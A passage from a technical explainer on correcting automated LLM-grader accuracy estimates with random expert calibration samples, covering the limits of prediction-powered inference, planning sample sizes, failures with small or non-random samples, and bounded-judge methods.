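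- The evaluator chooses the answers for the experts uniformly at random.
- The method of correction is unbiased and uses only the marks, not the content of the questions.

A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader makes 10 mistakes. If the grader catches 6 of the 10 wrong answers, it misses 4, so its other 6 mistakes must be right answers that it rejected. Only half of its rejections are correct, however many wrong answers it catches. At best, it rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each expert mark is worth at most 1.8 expert marks used without the grader.

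The requirement of at least 50% agreement excludes graders that are wrong more than half the time. A grader that was always wrong would be perfectly informative, because the evaluator could reverse its marks.

An automated grader that often agrees with experts may still not reduce the number of expert labels needed. If a model is right on 95% of questions, a grader that passes 95% of its answers at random agrees with the experts about 90% of the time. Its grades are unrelated to correctness, so using them saves no expert labels.

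Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real graders on MMLU and MT-Bench. It stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability that the grader assigned to an answer, instead of a pass/fail verdict, raised the limit somewhat. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. The proof matters most for evaluating the newest models, since there may be no grader as good as the model being tested.

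In the worked example, the grader agreed with the experts on 82% of answers and the model was right on 68%, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply. The grader's actual limit was still lower, at 1.48.

Automated grading saves more expert time when marking is easier than answering, and reference answers can make it easier. The error rates from Han and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 5.5 on solar-cell questions give a $\rho^2$ of about 0.31 without references and 0.97 with them. One expert mark would then be worth at most 1.45 marks without references and roughly 30 with them. If writing a reference takes no longer than marking an answer, an expert's time may be better spent on references, especially when many models will answer the same questions. The evaluator still needs a calibration sample to confirm that the grader uses the references correctly.

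### How many expert marks a given margin needs

Arawjo gives a formula for planning the sample with the tuned correction. If experts mark $n$ answers out of a total of $N_{\text{all}}$ that the grader marks, their marks are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - n/N_{\text{all}}\right)}$$

In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.32, $n$ is 100 and $N_{\text{all}}$ is 1,100, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 141. The margin of error is then $1.96\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n_{\text{eff}}}$, or ±7.7 points. The next table uses the example's rates to show how many expert marks each margin requires.

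| Margin | Experts alone | Untuned correction, 1,000 further automated marks | Tuned correction, 1,000 further automated marks | Tuned correction, unlimited automated marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 84 | 68 | 59 | 57 |
| ±5 points | 335 | 338 | 248 | 227 |
| ±3 points | 929 | 2,230 | 759 | 630 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many expert marks, with or without a grader. For small margins, the untuned correction needs more expert marks than using experts alone, because the sampling error of the 1,000 automated marks accounts for much of the permitted margin.

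The evaluator doesn't know $\rho$ in advance but can try a range of plausible values or measure it in a small pilot. Arawjo suggests that a grader is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. The worked example falls between these thresholds. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning sample sizes.

Adding automated marks to a small expert sample makes an estimate more precise, but the gain levels off well before the marks become expensive. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) estimated how many of the top four results in a shopping search were relevant. With 30 human-marked searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 searches marked by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-marked searches would have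 given. Those automated marks cost $946, but 3,000 of them, or 100 per human-marked search, gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47.

### Which answers the experts should mark

The evaluator should use a random number generator to choose which answers experts grade, and fix the list before anyone looks at the answers. The evaluator can also draw a set number from each model or topic, as long as they correct each group separately and weight the groups by size.

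The experts could also mark a larger share of the answers that the grader rejected. The evaluator would then weight the fraction of correct answers among passes and among rejections by how often the grader gave each verdict, as in $0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.15$. This would help very little in the worked example, because the experts disagreed with passes and rejections about equally often (19% and 15%). It can help when nearly all the grader's errors are in one group.

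For the statistics questions, expert marks on only 60 random answers out of 300 would give the tuned correction a margin of about ±10 points for the three models together, assuming the worked example's error rates. Each model alone would have only about 20 expert marks and a margin of about ±18 points, so the evaluator could tell the models apart only if they differed greatly.

A statistician who has solved a question can mark all three models' letters on it with almost no extra work. The 60 random answers would involve about 49 different questions, so marking every letter on those questions would give about 147 marks instead of 60, or 49 per model. The margin of error must then allow for clustering by question. The written justifications would still take extra work, since someone has to read each one.

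### Why very small samples fail

With very few expert marks, the evaluator may not see any of the grader's errors. In the worked example, the grader disagrees with the experts on 18% of answers. The chance that a random sample contains no disagreement at all is $0.82^n$:

| Expert marks | Chance of perfect agreement |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 30 | 0.3% |

When this happens, the formula gives the same result as it would for a perfect grader. The correction and the variance of $f - y$ are both zero, so the evaluator reports 80% with the original interval of 77.5% to 82.5%. This result looks better than a proper correction because its margin is smaller.

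Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human marks, and the paper recommends at least 30 for each model or other condition. Even 30 can be too few when the automated grader is accurate. A grader that errs on 5% of answers will agree with all 30 human marks about a fifth of the time.

When the expert and the automated grader agree on every answer in a small sample, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers, one that the grader wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. For a sample of 15, this leaves the estimate at 80% but widens the interval to about 64% to 96%. That range is wide, but it now includes 68%. The evaluator should disclose the adjustment.

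Tuning the weight $\lambda$ is also unreliable with few marks. In large samples, the tuned correction is never less precise than the experts' marks alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this guarantee fails in small samples, because the evaluator has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few marks. For data that follow a bell curve, the correction helps only if $\rho$ exceeds

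$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The threshold correlation is 0.10 for 100 marks, 0.24 for 20 and 0.58 for 5, so the worked example's grader, with a correlation of 0.57, would fall just short of it with five marks. The exact threshold is different for pass/fail marks. In one pass/fail example, Mani and colleagues compared methods across a range of plausible graders. With 20 marks, no single method was best for every grader, but with 50 the tuned correction was.

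Using the same marks to choose $\lambda$ and to calculate the interval also makes the interval too narrow. One remedy is to split the expert marks in half, choose $\lambda$ on one half and estimate accuracy on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. Each $\lambda$ is then chosen from half as many marks, so the grader has to be somewhat better before it helps.

### How other failures appear

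A calibration sample that isn't random can make the correction too large or too small. Suppose the evaluator sends the experts only answers to questions the models disagreed on. If the grader overstates accuracy by 25 points on those answers but by 12 points overall, the evaluator will correct a measured accuracy of 80% to 55% instead of 68%.

Comparing the grader's pass rates on the calibration sample and on the other answers can reveal an unrepresentative sample without any more expert marks. For example, the grader might pass 60% of a 100-answer sample but 80% of the other answers. A random sample of that size would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 points. Equal pass rates don't prove that the sample is random, since it could still differ in other ways, such as topic or answer length, which are also worth comparing.

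Improving the grader's prompt on the calibration sample causes a less visible problem. If the evaluator reads the 18 disagreements and rewords the prompt until only 5 remain, some of the improvement will apply only to those 100 answers, and the correction will be too small. The problem shows up as lower agreement on newly marked answers. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the grader on a separate set, and counts even informal changes to the prompt as tuning.

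A company may replace the grader with a new version while keeping its name. The evaluator can detect this by running the grader on the calibration sample again. If it usually repeats 97% of its verdicts and now repeats 88%, the grader has probably changed. As Fiedler points out, the expert marks assess the answers and don't depend on the grader. They are therefore still valid, and the evaluator only has to run the new version on the calibration sample and the remaining answers.

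A new version of the answering model takes more work to handle, because it writes new answers and the experts have to mark a sample of them. The first sign of the change may be a jump in the grader's pass rate, say from 80% to 88%. The jump could mean either that the model has improved or that its wrong answers have become more persuasive. Divekar warns that an old calibration sample can also give the wrong correction if users' questions change over time.

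Errors in the expert marks are the hardest to notice, because the correction estimates how many answers experts would pass, not how many are right. Suppose the experts pass every right answer but also mistakenly pass 10% of the wrong ones. If they pass 68% of all answers, the true accuracy is about 64%. Collecting more automated or expert marks of the same quality would not reveal the difference.

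Random expert errors at least lower agreement with the grader and widen the interval, but mistakes that the experts and the grader both miss raise agreement and make the correction look more precise. The evaluator can look for these shared misses by having a second expert mark some answers independently or by planting known errors.

### Using bounds on the grader's errors

Sometimes the evaluator has too few expert marks for a useful correction but knows bounds on the grader's sensitivity and specificity, for instance from earlier tests. These bounds alone usually leave a wide range of possible accuracies.

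*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such bounds with a small expert sample. Its method finds the model's accuracy and the grader's sensitivity and specificity that best explain all the marks, while keeping the grader's error rates within the bounds. The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but in the paper's experiments they were ranges estimated from the expert sample, with a 75% probability of containing the grader's true rates. These ranges narrow as experts mark more answers.

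The limits stop a few unusual marks from producing an implausible error rate, so the estimate varies less by chance, but it becomes biased if the true error rates lie outside the limits. On simulated and real data, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 5% for the typical error. A version that grouped the answers by the grader's confidence reduced the squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, or about 16% for the typical error.

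The gains were largest with few expert marks, which is when evaluators most need help, but they were still modest. A 30% reduction in squared error is equivalent to having about 43% more expert marks, such as 43 instead of 30. An evaluator who can obtain those 13 extra marks would get a similar improvement without the risk of bias from wrong limits.
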